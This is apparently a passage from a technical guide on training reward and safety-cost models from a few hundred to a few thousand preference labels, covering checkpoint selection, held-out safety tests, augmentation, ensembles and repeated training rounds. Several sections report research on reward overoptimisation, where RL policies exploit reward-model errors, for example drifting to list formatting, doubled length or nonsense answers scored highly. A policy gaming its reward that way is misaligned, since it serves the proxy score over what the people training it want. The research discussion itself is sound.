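| Checkpoint | Unsafe responses missed | Safe responses flagged | Classification accuracy | Predicted violation rate (observed: 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 of 40 (50%) | 8 of 160 (5%) | 86% | 14% |
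| B | 16 of 40 (40%) | 16 of 160 (10%) | 84% | 20% |
| C | 6 of 40 (15%) | 28 of 160 (18%) | 83% | 31% |

Checkpoint A is the most accurate, although it misses half the unsafe responses. Checkpoint B predicts the violation rate exactly, but only because its 16 misses and 16 false alarms cancel out. PbCRL's online adjustment of δ can go wrong in the same way. Checkpoint C catches the most unsafe responses but would make the policy more cautious than necessary.

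Moving the threshold between safe and unsafe can change this trade-off without further training. For example, subtracting 0.5 from every cost reduces false alarms but increases misses. The team should therefore compare checkpoints at the same miss rate, such as 10%, and choose the one that flags the fewest safe responses. It can then apply the offset that gives the chosen model that miss rate and confirm the result on the test set.

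The team can also test whether the unsafe scores are large enough to give the right average, which none of these checks shows. They can group responses by the policy that produced them and plot each group's average learned cost against its share of unsafe labels. The average cost should cross the limit at about the share of unsafe responses the team is willing to accept. If some labels also record severity, the team can check whether the worst responses get much higher costs than borderline ones.

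The number of unsafe examples limits how precisely the team can estimate the miss rate. With 6 misses out of 40, the 95% interval is about ±11 points. Even a model that misses none of the 40 could have a true miss rate of up to about 7%. If only 2% of a policy's responses are unsafe, finding 40 of them takes about 2,000 labels. The team can collect extra unsafe examples to measure misses, but it needs a representative sample to compare predicted and observed violation rates.

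The validation loss should include both the comparison and label terms, and the usual patience rule can use their total. The team should also record each term separately, because better ranking can hide a less accurate boundary between safe and unsafe responses. The team can then apply the checks above to the few checkpoints with the lowest losses.

### A held-out safety test

Once the team has used a cost model to train a policy, it can test whether that policy's average cost is reliably below the limit. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, built such a test into a method called HC-RLHF:

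1. Set aside some prompts for the safety test and train the policy on the rest. Use a stricter limit than the real one during training, so that the policy is likely to pass.
2. Generate a response to each held-out prompt and score it with the cost model.
3. Compute an upper confidence bound, average cost + t × (standard deviation / √m), where m is the number of responses and t comes from Student's t-distribution.
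4. Return the policy only if the bound is at or below the limit. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

The researchers chose t so that a policy whose true average cost is over the limit has at most about a 10% chance of passing. Suppose the average cost is −0.10 and the standard deviation is 3. With 4,000 held-out prompts, the number they used in their larger experiments, the bound is about −0.04 and the policy passes a limit of zero. With 100 prompts, the bound is 0.29 and the policy fails.

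In 30 trials with 1,000 training prompts each and a 1.5-billion-parameter model, every policy passed the test and none was over the limit on a larger held-out set. If the trials were independent, this would put the failure rate below about 9.5% with 95% confidence. But the training sets were resamples of the same data, so the trials weren't fully independent. None of the policies tested was unsafe, so the experiment also didn't show whether the test would reject an unsafe one.

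Chittepu and colleagues then compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF at limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12, using a 3-billion-parameter model and one run per limit. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

HC-RLHF's guarantee covers learned cost rather than harm as people judge it. The method trains its cost model with the plain Bradley–Terry loss, without safety labels, so the zero point is arbitrary, and shifting every cost by the same amount could turn a failed test into a pass. A team that wants to use this test should train its cost model with safety labels and check that zero separates safe responses from unsafe ones before running the test.

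The guarantee also holds only if users' prompts resemble the test prompts and the team runs the test once. If a team tests five policies on separate sets of prompts, and each policy is just over the limit, there is a 41% chance that at least one passes. The team should use other data to choose its checkpoints and save the safety prompts for the final policy.

For the most important decisions, the team can replace the learned costs with human labels. If people label 12 of 400 responses unsafe, the observed rate is 3% and an approximate 90% upper bound is 4.1%. This bound depends on the labelers but not on the cost model.

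## Training with a few hundred or a few thousand labels

Chance has much more influence on a reward model trained on 1,000 preference pairs than on one trained on 100,000. Suppose that some feature, such as a refusal to give medical advice, distinguishes the two responses in one pair in a thousand. A training set of 800 pairs has a 45% chance of containing no such pair and a 36% chance of containing exactly one. If there is only one, its label has about a 19% chance of being wrong, judging by the agreement between Dai and colleagues' labellers. In 80,000 pairs the feature would appear about 80 times, and most of those labels would almost certainly be right.

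Accidental patterns also look more reliable in a small dataset. Suppose that 100 details have nothing to do with quality, and that each is present in only one of the two responses in 20 of the 800 pairs. By chance, about four of these details will fall on the same side, preferred or rejected, in at least 15 of their 20 pairs. With 100 times as much data, each detail would distinguish the responses in 2,000 pairs and would typically stray only about 1 percentage point from an even split.

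A validation set also leaves fewer labels for training. If accuracy rises by 1 to 5 points each time the training data doubles, moving 200 of 1,000 pairs into a validation set lowers accuracy by about 0.3 to 1.6 points. The team can then use those 200 pairs to measure accuracy with a standard error of 3.2 points.

### How accuracy grows with the number of labels

The range of 1 to 5 points comes from larger datasets. Stiennon and colleagues (2020) found the lower end, a gain of 1.1 points per doubling between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons of summaries. Shen, Sharma and Qin repeated the measurement in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), using four public datasets and models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. The Safe RLHF data gave the largest average gains, 2.4 to 4.7% per doubling, but on the helpful and harmless dialogue data, 10 to 25% of the pairs were enough to reach 95% of the final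 accuracy. On every dataset, larger models gained less from each doubling.

These gains applied to held-out pairs from the same dataset. On RewardBench, more data often made no difference and sometimes lowered the score, and training on 10,000 Safe RLHF examples gave a higher score than training on 140,000 from the dialogue data. A small dataset that matches the intended use can therefore produce a better reward model than a large one that doesn't.

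Newer work suggests that reward models still need many labels to reach their best performance. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) tested ways of choosing which responses to label, and its reward models needed 40,000 samples to match the benchmark scores of training on the complete dataset. Random selection worked well for reward models, while a method that selected for large differences in quality generalised poorly. Shen and colleagues found that training only on pairs with dissimilar responses often helped their smallest model but made little difference at 1 billion parameters or more. A random sample of realistic prompts and responses is therefore difficult to improve on for a first batch of labels.

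### Experiments with 100 comparisons

In *Argumentative Reward Learning* (2022), Ward, Belardinelli and Toni trained a reward model on 100 human comparisons of an agent's paths through a maze. The model ranked 79.8% of test pairs correctly, but a map of its scores showed high rewards for moving down near the starting position, and the policy trained on it only moved down. Ward and colleagues call this overfitting, although they don't report training accuracy, so the gap between training and test accuracy is unknown. With 200 comparisons, test accuracy rose to 89.6%.

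A later experiment achieved more with the same number of comparisons by starting from a pretrained network. *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (Jelley, Cao and colleagues, 2024) used a video game in which players run to one of three "jumppads" that launch them onto the main island. A program acted as the judge and ranked recordings in which the player reached the target jumppad first, then those in which the player reached another jumppad, then those in which the player reached none. Within each group, it ranked shorter recordings higher.

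One experiment compared two reward models, each with a small trainable network on top of a frozen encoder, the part that turns images into numbers. One encoder was the game-playing agent itself, which had learned to imitate 9,875 hours of human play. The other was a random projection of the pixels. With the agent's encoder, about 100 comparisons were enough for over 90% accuracy on new recordings. With the random encoder, results varied widely between runs. When the target was the right-hand jumppad, accuracy fell to about 20% as the number of comparisons grew.

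Jelley and colleagues suggest that the random-encoder model overfitted to an imbalance in the data. Of the recordings that reached the right-hand jumppad, 84% began at the same starting point, so the model may have learned to prefer short recordings from there. This explanation seems incomplete, because the test recordings came from the same agent and presumably had the same imbalance. A shortcut that worked in training should therefore have worked in testing, but the model's 20% accuracy means that it ranked most test pairs backwards. The number of updates also grew with the data, from about 200 for 100 comparisons to about 12,000 for the largest set, with a batch size of 2,048.

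The researchers got the 100 comparisons by pairing every recording in a set of only about 15 with every other, so much of the information in them overlapped. The labels contained no mistakes, and the task had a simple goal. A team with 100 human judgements of chatbot answers should expect much less than 90%.

### Choosing the starting model

A pretrained network helps because it already represents many of the differences that judges care about, so the labels are needed only to identify which ones matter. How much it helps depends on the network. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10 billion parameters on HelpSteer2. In this small dataset, people rated about 10,000 pairs of responses and clearly preferred one response in about 7,000 of them. The models trained on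 the ratings scored between 53.9% and 88.1% on RewardBench.

Size explains only part of that range. Four versions of one 8-billion-parameter model gave quite different results:

| Starting model | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained only on ordinary text | 72.9% |
| Tulu 3, after training on example answers | 84.2% |
| Tulu 3, after further training on preferences | 81.6% |
| Tulu 3, after final reinforcement learning | 80.2% |

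Teaching the model to follow instructions added 11 points. The later stages, which trained it to produce better answers, made it a slightly worse starting point for a reward model. Each figure comes from one training recipe with a tuned learning rate, so the small differences between the last three rows are less certain.

### Starting from other people's preferences

A team can also start from a model that has already learned to predict preferences. Askell and colleagues proposed this in 2021 and found that it reduced the number of labels needed for fine-tuning. In *WorldPM* (2025), Wang, Lin and colleagues tested it at a much larger scale. They trained models for one pass over 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, treating the answer with more net votes as preferred. They then fine-tuned the models on three ordinary preference datasets, keeping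 the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss each time.

The table compares the results with fine-tuning the same models without the StackExchange stage. The gains are averages over 18 tests of reward-model accuracy.

| Fine-tuning data | Pairs | Gain, 7B model | Gain, 72B model | Tests that got worse (7B, 72B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,000 | 2.6 points | 3.3 points | 3, 1 |
| UltraFeedback | 100,000 | 1.2 points | 1.4 points | 4, 5 |
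| RLHFlow | 800,000 | 1.3 points | 0.3 points | 1, 7 |

The smallest dataset benefited most. The largest single gain, 8.6 points, was for the 72-billion-parameter model on pairs of computer programs. The datasets also differ in content, so comparing subsets of one dataset would give stronger evidence that size matters. Still, the *Nemotron-Cascade* result described earlier fits this pattern, since preference pretraining gave no lasting advantage with 82,000 pairs.

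Preference pretraining may also weaken a reward model's tendency to rank longer answers higher. Very early in the StackExchange training, the model ranked 82% of validation pairs correctly when voters had preferred the longer answer, but only 57% when they had preferred the shorter one. Accuracy then stayed roughly level on the pairs where the longer answer had won, and rose slowly over millions of training pairs on the others. A run on 1,000 pairs ends long before that improvement, so a model without this pretraining is likely to keep favoring longer answers.

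Fine-tuning can erase some of the benefit. The pretrained models scored around 90% on RM-Bench's chat pairs, which test whether a model detects factual errors, but both sizes scored 82% after fine-tuning on HelpSteer2. A team should therefore test the preference-trained model on the team's own pairs before training it further. If the model already agrees with the team's judges, fine-tuning may make it worse. If the judges' tastes differ from those of StackExchange voters, a few hundred labels may not remove the preferences it learned from those voters.

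### Training fewer parameters

With so few labels, it seems natural to train only a small part of the network. The evidence shows that this costs little accuracy, but not that it reliably prevents overfitting. Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, compared three approaches on 1,000 pairs with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Each reward model picked the best of 16 answers to every test prompt, and a stronger reward model scored the picks:

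| What training changed | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 1.49 | 0.69 |
| A small set of added parameters (LoRA) | 1.28 | 0.57 |
| A two-layer network on frozen representations | 1.43 | 0.78 |

The small network did better than full training on summaries and nearly as well on dialogue, where full training led by 0.02 to 0.06 for each of the six starting models tested. LoRA did worst on both tasks, perhaps because of its settings, which the paper doesn't give. These scores measure the quality of the chosen answers rather than accuracy on held-out pairs, and they depend on the judgement of a single stronger model.

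Even the two-layer network has about a million parameters, a thousand per training pair, so it can still memorise the training data. Tao and colleagues stopped training early, with a patience of 5 epochs and a maximum of 20. In the video-game experiment, both reward models had frozen encoders and small trainable networks, yet one learned from 100 comparisons and the other failed. The knowledge in the frozen encoders evidently mattered more than the number of trainable parameters.

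The main advantage is speed, because the team runs the large model once on its 2,000 responses and stores the results. Each training run then takes very little time, so the team can use cross-validation with many settings and seeds.

### Weight penalties

There is little evidence that weight penalties help on small datasets. Jelley and colleagues added an L2 penalty of 0.1 because the scores of the best and worst recordings became too large, but they didn't publish a comparison with training without it.

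The usual form of weight decay has almost no effect in a short fine-tuning run. AdamW multiplies each weight by 1 − (learning rate × decay) at every update, so with a learning rate of 1e-5 and a decay of 0.1, 50 updates shrink the weights by 0.005%. The same decay has a much larger effect on a small network trained from scratch. At a learning rate of 1e-4, 12,000 updates would shrink its weights by about 11% if gradient updates didn't offset the decay. Weight decay also pulls a pretrained model's weights towards zero rather than towards their pretrained values. For a large model and a few hundred labels, limiting the number of updates controls overfitting more effectively than weight decay.

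### Ratings instead of binary labels

A binary label records which response is better, while a rating also shows by how much. Using ratings also removes one cause of overfitting. When a model is trained to predict a rating of 4, its loss is lowest at 4, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the preferred response's score rises further above the other's. The model can still memorise mistaken ratings.

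In HelpSteer2, people labelled the same responses with both attribute ratings and binary preferences, which allows a direct comparison. Ahrabian and colleagues trained each of their 40 models once on the ratings, which covered attributes such as correctness and verbosity, and once on the preferences. Training on ratings gave the better RewardBench score for 37 of the 40 models, and the average score was 75.6% with ratings and 62.6% with preferences. They also saw much more overfitting and instability when training on preferences with the Bradley–Terry loss.

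The type of label probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The rating models were trained for two epochs on about 20,000 responses, and the Bradley–Terry models for one epoch on the 7,000 or so pairs with a clear preference. If the batch size of 64 counts responses in the first case and pairs in the second, the rating models received about 635 updates and the Bradley–Terry models about 110, of which 20 were warm-up. The rating models were also trained on several numbers per response. The researchers combined these into one score, using the weights that best predicted the validation preferences.

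The *WorldPM* experiments suggest that the Bradley–Terry models were undertrained. In *WorldPM*, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model without preference pretraining averaged 89% across RewardBench's four categories after at least two epochs on HelpSteer2 pairs. In the comparison by Ahrabian and colleagues, a Qwen2.5 model of the same size scored 76% with binary labels and 87% with ratings. *WorldPM* corrects its scores for length and formatting, which may raise the 89% figure somewhat, but probably not by 13 points.

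Ahrabian and colleagues cite earlier work that found little difference between the two methods at about 70 billion parameters, and suggest that the gap shrinks as models get stronger. Their own results are mixed, with a gap of 10 points for Qwen2.5 7B but 16 for Gemma 2 9B, the best model in the study. Ratings are still worth collecting when they add little to the labelling time, since a team can convert them into pairs.

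Ranking several items at once is another way to get more information from each item a judge reads or watches. Five recordings can be ordered in 120 ways, so ranking them gives at most 1.4 bits per recording, nearly three times the 0.5 bits from separate pairs. Jelley and colleagues calculate 2 bits per recording, but that treats the 10 comparisons in the ranking as independent, which they are not.

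### Making extra training pairs

Data augmentation creates new training pairs without new human labels. Ward and colleagues grouped similar paths through the maze, ranked the groups by the human labels, and applied that ranking to all 4,115 pairs of dissimilar paths. With 100 human labels, this raised accuracy from 79.8% to 84.7%. With 200, accuracy barely changed (89.6% before and 89.3% after), but the resulting policy improved. When they repeated the process in rounds with new paths, augmentation made the policy worse.

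For language models, Tao and colleagues create new pairs from the network's internal representations instead of writing new text. Their method, LENS, has four steps:

1. Run the language model on every response and store its final representation, a list of 4,096 numbers.
2. Train a small network, a variational autoencoder, to compress each representation to 16 numbers and reconstruct the original. An extra term in the loss pushes preferred and rejected responses apart.
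3. Add a little random noise to the compressed versions and expand them again, which gives slightly different representations.
4. Pair new and original preferred representations with new and original rejected ones, and train the reward model on all the pairs.

They compared this with other ways of enlarging the same 1,000 pairs eightfold:

| Source of the extra pairs | Dialogue, before → after | Summaries, before → after |
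|---|---|---|
| LENS | 1.43 → 2.20 | 0.78 → 1.48 |
| New responses ranked by a trained reward model | 1.49 → 1.93 | 0.69 → 1.23 |
| New responses ranked by the model's own probabilities | 1.49 → 1.32 | 0.69 → 0.62 |
| Noise added directly to the representations | 1.43 → 1.46 | 0.78 → 0.79 |
| Representations drawn from a normal distribution | 1.43 → 0.94 | 0.78 → 0.43 |

Poor augmentation is worse than none. The last method did more damage as it added more pairs. LENS was also sensitive to the amount of noise. With fourfold augmentation on dialogue, the best setting scored 1.96, one with too little noise scored 1.63, and one with too much scored 1.51.

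LENS did surprisingly well with only 1,000 pairs, since the reward model behind the second row had trained on more than 100,000. Eight times as many pairs also means eight times as many updates per epoch, which could account for part of the gain. At 100 original pairs, fourfold augmentation raised the score from 0.68 to 0.93. Collecting 900 more real pairs would have raised it to 1.43, so the gain from augmentation was about a third of the gain from collecting more data.

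LENS adds no new judgements and copies every labelling mistake along with the correct labels. Tao and colleagues prove that a new pair keeps the original order if the true difference in reward is large enough compared with the noise and the reconstruction error. Pairs with similar true rewards are therefore the most likely to be reversed. A team using cross-validation has to train the autoencoder separately for each split, on the training folds alone. Otherwise, the held-out labels affect the training data.

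*GFRIEND* (2025) applies data augmentation to generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before judging. It reports that models trained on a few examples performed about as well as models trained on large datasets. Iterative data smoothing, which softens labels instead of adding pairs, is another option when many comparisons appear only rarely in the data.

### A plan for 1,000 pairs

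The following plan uses every label for both training and validation. It assumes an instruction-tuned or preference-trained model with about a billion parameters, all of them trainable.

1. Divide the prompts into five folds of about 200 pairs each, keeping all the pairs from a prompt together.
2. Record two baselines on all 1,000 pairs: the accuracy of always choosing the longer response and, if the starting model already gives scores, its accuracy before any training.
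3. Train on four folds for three epochs at a batch size of 32. This takes 25 updates per pass and 75 in total. Raise the learning rate over the first 4 updates and then hold it constant, so that one run gives valid results for one, two and three epochs.
4. After each epoch, compute the loss on every pair in the held-out fold.
5. Repeat this for all five folds at learning rates of 3e-6, 1e-5 and 3e-5, which makes 15 runs and 1,125 updates.
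6. For each learning rate and number of epochs, average the held-out losses over all 1,000 pairs. Choose the combination with the lowest average.
7. Train the final model on all 1,000 pairs with those settings.

The pooled held-out losses might look like this:

| Learning rate | One epoch | Two epochs | Three epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3e-6 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| 1e-5 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| 3e-5 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

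The team would choose two epochs at 1e-5. One epoch at 3e-5 is almost as good. If the per-pair difference between the two losses has a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of the average difference is 0.006, so a difference of 0.01 could easily be chance. At 3e-6, the loss is still falling after three epochs, so longer runs at that rate would be worth trying.

At 70% accuracy, the pooled result has a standard error of 1.4 points, compared with 3.2 for a single fold. The 95% interval is about ±2.8 points, or about ±4.5 if cross-validation needs as large a correction here as in the simulation by Bates and colleagues. Because the team picked the best of nine combinations, it needs newly labelled pairs to measure an accuracy it can publish.

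Comparing the 70% with a baseline shows how much better the model is than a simple rule, such as always choosing the longer response. Suppose that judges preferred the longer response in 620 of the 1,000 pairs, and that the model is right on 85% of those but on only 45% of the other 380. Its overall accuracy is about 70%, which is 8 points better than the rule, but it does worse than guessing when judges preferred the shorter response. More epochs are unlikely to fix this. The team needs more pairs in which the shorter response is better, or a different starting model.

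With six pairs per prompt, the correction for related pairs described earlier raises the standard error from 1.4 to about 2.0 points. The plan can also fail if the team collected the data in a flawed way, because all five folds would share the flaw. A model that exploited an imbalance like the one in the video-game recordings would score well on every held-out fold. To test for this, the team can hold out one starting point, labeller or source at a time instead of random prompts.

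The final model trains on every label, so none are left to test it. A bad seed could spoil it without affecting the cross-validation results. The team can train three final models with different seeds and compare their rankings on a few hundred unlabelled pairs. If the rankings often differ, the team should consider using an ensemble or collecting more labels.

Cross-validation also gives every pair a prediction from a model that never trained on it, which helps find labelling mistakes. A second person can relabel the 50 pairs with the highest held-out losses without seeing the original labels. The team should then rerun the folds, but it can't count the whole rise in accuracy as an improvement, because it corrected only labels that the models disagreed with. Relabelling a random sample as well gives a fairer estimate of the labelling error rate.

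With 300 pairs, the same plan works at a batch size of 8, which gives 30 updates per pass on 240 training pairs. The pooled standard error is 2.6 points, so the team should compare fewer settings. With 5,000 pairs, a single validation set of 1,000 gives the same standard error as the full cross-validation here, 1.4 points, and one run per setting is enough.

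## What an overfitted model does to the policy that uses it

A reward model's lower held-out score matters only if it leads to a worse policy. It usually does in best-of-N sampling, where the reward model picks one of several finished answers. The link is much weaker in reinforcement learning, where reward models with quite different scores have produced equally good policies.

### Two tests in RewardBench 2

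*RewardBench 2* tested both uses. For best-of-N sampling, Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. Each of 113 reward models then picked the answer it scored highest. The average grade of a model's picks had a correlation of 0.87 with its benchmark score. The paper used a fairly weak model to write the answers because stronger ones got so many questions right that the choice among 16 answers mattered less.

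For reinforcement learning, the developers trained copies of the same Tulu model against 17 reward models and averaged the results over nine tasks. The starting policy scored 54.1. Nine of the reward models came from the Tulu family, had been trained on prompts like those used for the policy, and had benchmark scores between 49.8 and 68.7. The policies trained against these nine all finished between 59.5 and 60.7. Among the nine, the benchmark score correlated at 0.72 with the best-of-N result and at −0.25 with the reinforcement-learning result, and the second correlation is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. Very bad reward models did get low benchmark scores. Three that the developers had trained on reversed labels scored 42.0, 21.9 and 6.1 on the benchmark, and their policies scored 56.4, 54.2 and 38.0 on the tasks.

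Six of the nine reward models had the same starting model and the same 270,000 pairs:

| Learning rate | Epochs | Benchmark | Best of 16 | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3e-6 | 1 | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| 3e-6 (another run) | 1 | 59.1 | 53.0 | 60.3 |
| 1e-6 | 2 | 60.0 | 52.2 | 60.1 |
| 1e-6 | 3 | 59.9 | 51.2 | 59.6 |
| 2e-5 | 1 | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| 2e-5 | 3 | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |

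The model in the last row scored 10.2 points lower than the one in the first row on the benchmark and 5.6 points lower in best-of-N sampling. Yet the policy trained with it scored 0.7 points higher after reinforcement learning. That advantage means little, because two runs with identical listed settings produced policies 0.8 points apart. Those two runs differed by 0.6 points in best-of-N sampling, so the 5.6-point drop is probably real. The first and last rows differ in both learning rate and number of epochs. At a learning rate of 1e-6, the extra epochs lowered the best-of-N score by 1.0 point, and at 2e-5 they lowered it by 3.5 points. They lowered the policy's score by 0.5 points at both rates.

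The reinforcement-learning column reports the score of the best intermediate checkpoint across several training settings, so a policy that peaked at 60.2 and then collapsed would get the same score as one that stayed at 60.2. The result suggests that an overfitted reward model can still produce a good policy if the developer has real test scores to decide when to stop. A developer without those scores could easily train past the peak.

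### Why the two uses differ

In best-of-N sampling, one wrongly inflated score among the 16 is enough to select a bad answer. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect reward model would pick an answer 1.77 above average. The noisy one picks an answer that scores 2.50 above average but is really only 1.25 better. Gao and colleagues derived the general rule, which is that the real share of the gain equals

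variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error).

If overfitting doubles the variance of the error, the real gain falls from 1.25 to 1.02.

Reinforcement learning combines the scores of many answers in each update, and the policy learns tendencies that carry over between prompts. Errors tied to single answers can partly cancel, while a shared error, such as a bias toward long answers, pushes every update in the same direction. Memorised labelling mistakes are probably mostly tied to single answers, so they would do less harm here than in best-of-N sampling.

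The size of the score differences also matters. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied score variance, which measures how widely a reward model's scores are spread over the answers that the policy is likely to give to a prompt. In the simplest kind of policy, with one adjustable number per answer, the gradient of the average reward pushes each answer up or down by

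probability of the answer × (its score − the policy's average score).

The invented example below has two reward models that rank three answers perfectly:

| Answer | Probability | Score from model X | Score from model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (best) | 49.5% | 1 | 1 |
| B | 49.5% | 0 | 0.9 |
| C (worst) | 1% | −1 | −1 |
| Push on A | | 0.25 | 0.03 |

Best-of-N sampling gives the same result with either model. In reinforcement learning, model X pushes the policy toward A about seven times as hard as model Y does, because most of model Y's range goes to an answer that the policy almost never gives.

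Razin and colleagues proved that low variance makes learning slow, no matter how accurate the reward model is. Their lower bound on the training time needed for a given improvement scales as the variance to the power of −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times smaller raises the bound tenfold.

In one set of experiments, a larger reward model served as the true reward, and the policy had 2.8 billion parameters. One reward model was built by moving the true scores closer together without changing their ranking. It was 100% accurate, but the policy improved much more slowly with it than with trained reward models that ranked only 59 to 66% of the policy's own answer pairs correctly. For the first couple of epochs, a trained reward model worked better than the true reward. With longer training, the true quality of policies trained on learned scores levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

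After one epoch, the policy's true improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with score variance, 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy, and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. These figures come from a handful of reward models, one of them deliberately extreme, so they don't show that accuracy is harmful.

Score variance may help explain the *RewardBench 2* results, since training a reward model for longer widens its score gaps. Developers usually penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point, using the KL divergence to measure how far its output probabilities have shifted. Doubling every score then has the same effect as halving the penalty, unless the developer normalises the scores first. An overtrained reward model could therefore move the policy further from its starting point and partly make up for its lower accuracy. Nobody has tested this explanation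 on the *RewardBench 2* models.

### Matching the reward model to the policy

In *RewardBench 2*, a mismatch between reward model and policy hurt the trained policy far more than extra epochs did. Three of the 17 reward models started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of a Tulu model. They had the highest benchmark scores of the group (69.4 to 72.9) and the best results in best-of-N sampling, where they chose among Tulu's answers. But the policies trained with them reached only 54.5 to 56.4, barely better than the starting policy. Repeating these runs with a weaker KL penalty did not remove the gap.

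Two more reward models started from Tulu but were trained only on the Skywork pairs, whose prompts differed from those used in policy training. The policies trained with these reward models scored 57.0 and 58.5.

The cause isn't certain. Razin and colleagues proved that the same reward model can have high score variance for one policy and low variance for another, and in their tests the best reward model depended on the policy. *RewardBench 2* recommends copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model rather than using the finished model. A team with few labels may have to compromise, because the strongest available starting model is a good choice for best-of-N sampling but may be a poor one for reinforcement learning if it comes from a different model family than the policy.

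### Overoptimisation and the amount of data

The 2022 experiments by Gao and colleagues show how the reward model's training data affects what happens under stronger optimisation. They measured the policy's distance from its starting point as d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-N sampling, the true reward followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

which rises, peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. They fitted this formula to results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Independent errors alone would only slow the growth in true reward, so the fall needs another explanation. The most likely one is that the policy's outputs move away from the reward model's training data.

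Best-of-N sampling moves away from the initial policy slowly as N grows. Choosing from 16 answers gives a distance of about 1.35, and doubling that distance takes about 4,200 answers. A best-of-16 test is therefore weak evidence about overoptimisation under heavier use. In one example, the prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 answers, a small reward model picked "A sponge". From 100, it picked a sentence about tornadoes. It gave that sentence a score of 0.90, but the true reward was −0.34.

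More comparisons gave higher true rewards and less overoptimisation. Below about 2,000, reward models of every size had a validation loss close to chance, and optimising against them achieved little. To find out whether these models simply needed more updates, the researchers trained some for four epochs:

| Training | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons, one epoch | 0.686 |
| 2,000 comparisons, four epochs | 0.684 |
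| 8,000 comparisons, one epoch | 0.655 |

Guessing gives a loss of 0.693. Training for four epochs left the policy's true reward unchanged, while four times as much data improved it substantially. The labels contained no mistakes, so repeating the data had little chance to do harm. The threshold of 2,000 pairs is probably specific to these models and this learning rate, since Tao and colleagues got useful reward models from 1,000 pairs with a newer 8-billion-parameter model.

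Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that reward models with the same validation loss withstand optimisation equally well, regardless of their size or the amount of training data. That supports using validation loss to compare reward models, but only when the losses differ by a lot. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. The one with the highest validation loss didn't lead to overoptimisation, while some with lower losses did.

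### What ensembles changed

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and combines the results. Coste and colleagues trained their reward models for five epochs on 46,000 pairs, in some experiments with a quarter of the labels deliberately reversed. They compared three ways of combining five scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. The invented example below uses a penalty of half the variance:

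| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| B | 1.5 from all five | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The mean selects A because of one extreme score. Both of the cautious rules select B.

In best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 answers, ensembles improved the final true reward by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, compared with the average single reward model. Averaging the members' scores led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy, but neither cautious rule did. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the policy's performance. An ensemble of four or five reward models was enough.

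Ensembles work only where their members make different mistakes. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each task and model size. They fine-tuned five pretrained networks, which differed only in their random seeds, five times each. On the two tasks with preference data, the models' held-out accuracy had a standard deviation of less than 1 percentage point. Yet two reward models built on different pretrained networks scored different answers highest out of the same 16 more than half the time. During reinforcement learning, the models' scores for the policy's outputs agreed even less.

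An ensemble built from different pretrained networks worked better than one that varied only the fine-tuning seed. Summaries picked by the first kind of ensemble beat the starting policy's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for the second kind and 85.3% for a single reward model. Few teams can pretrain several networks, but many could fine-tune several existing ones.

Some errors appeared in every member of the ensemble. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were formatted as lists, but after reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were. Summaries doubled in length. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains this mathematically. Averaging more models removes independent errors, but if the members share a bias, training converges to the policy that scores best on the biased average.

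A team that builds an ensemble also has to put the models' scores on a common scale. The Bradley–Terry loss ignores constant shifts, so one model may score every answer to a prompt higher than another model does, which makes the lowest of five scores meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues fixed this with a small penalty on the squared sum of each pair's scores.

### Repeated rounds of reward and policy training

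Another remedy is to collect new labels on the trained policy's outputs and repeat the training. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with small models, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. In each round, they added preferences on 1,000 prompts and trained a new reward model for five epochs.

After the first round, the policy's true reward fell sharply and became negative once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at the same distance. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

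Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best. By the fourth round, the pooled reward model had four times as many pairs and, at a batch size of 32, trained for about 625 updates instead of 156, so part of its advantage may come from longer training. But reward models trained on only the newest 1,000 pairs, or on a sample of the same size from all rounds, also did much better than those from the first round. Labels on the policy's current outputs evidently help even when the amount of data stays the same.

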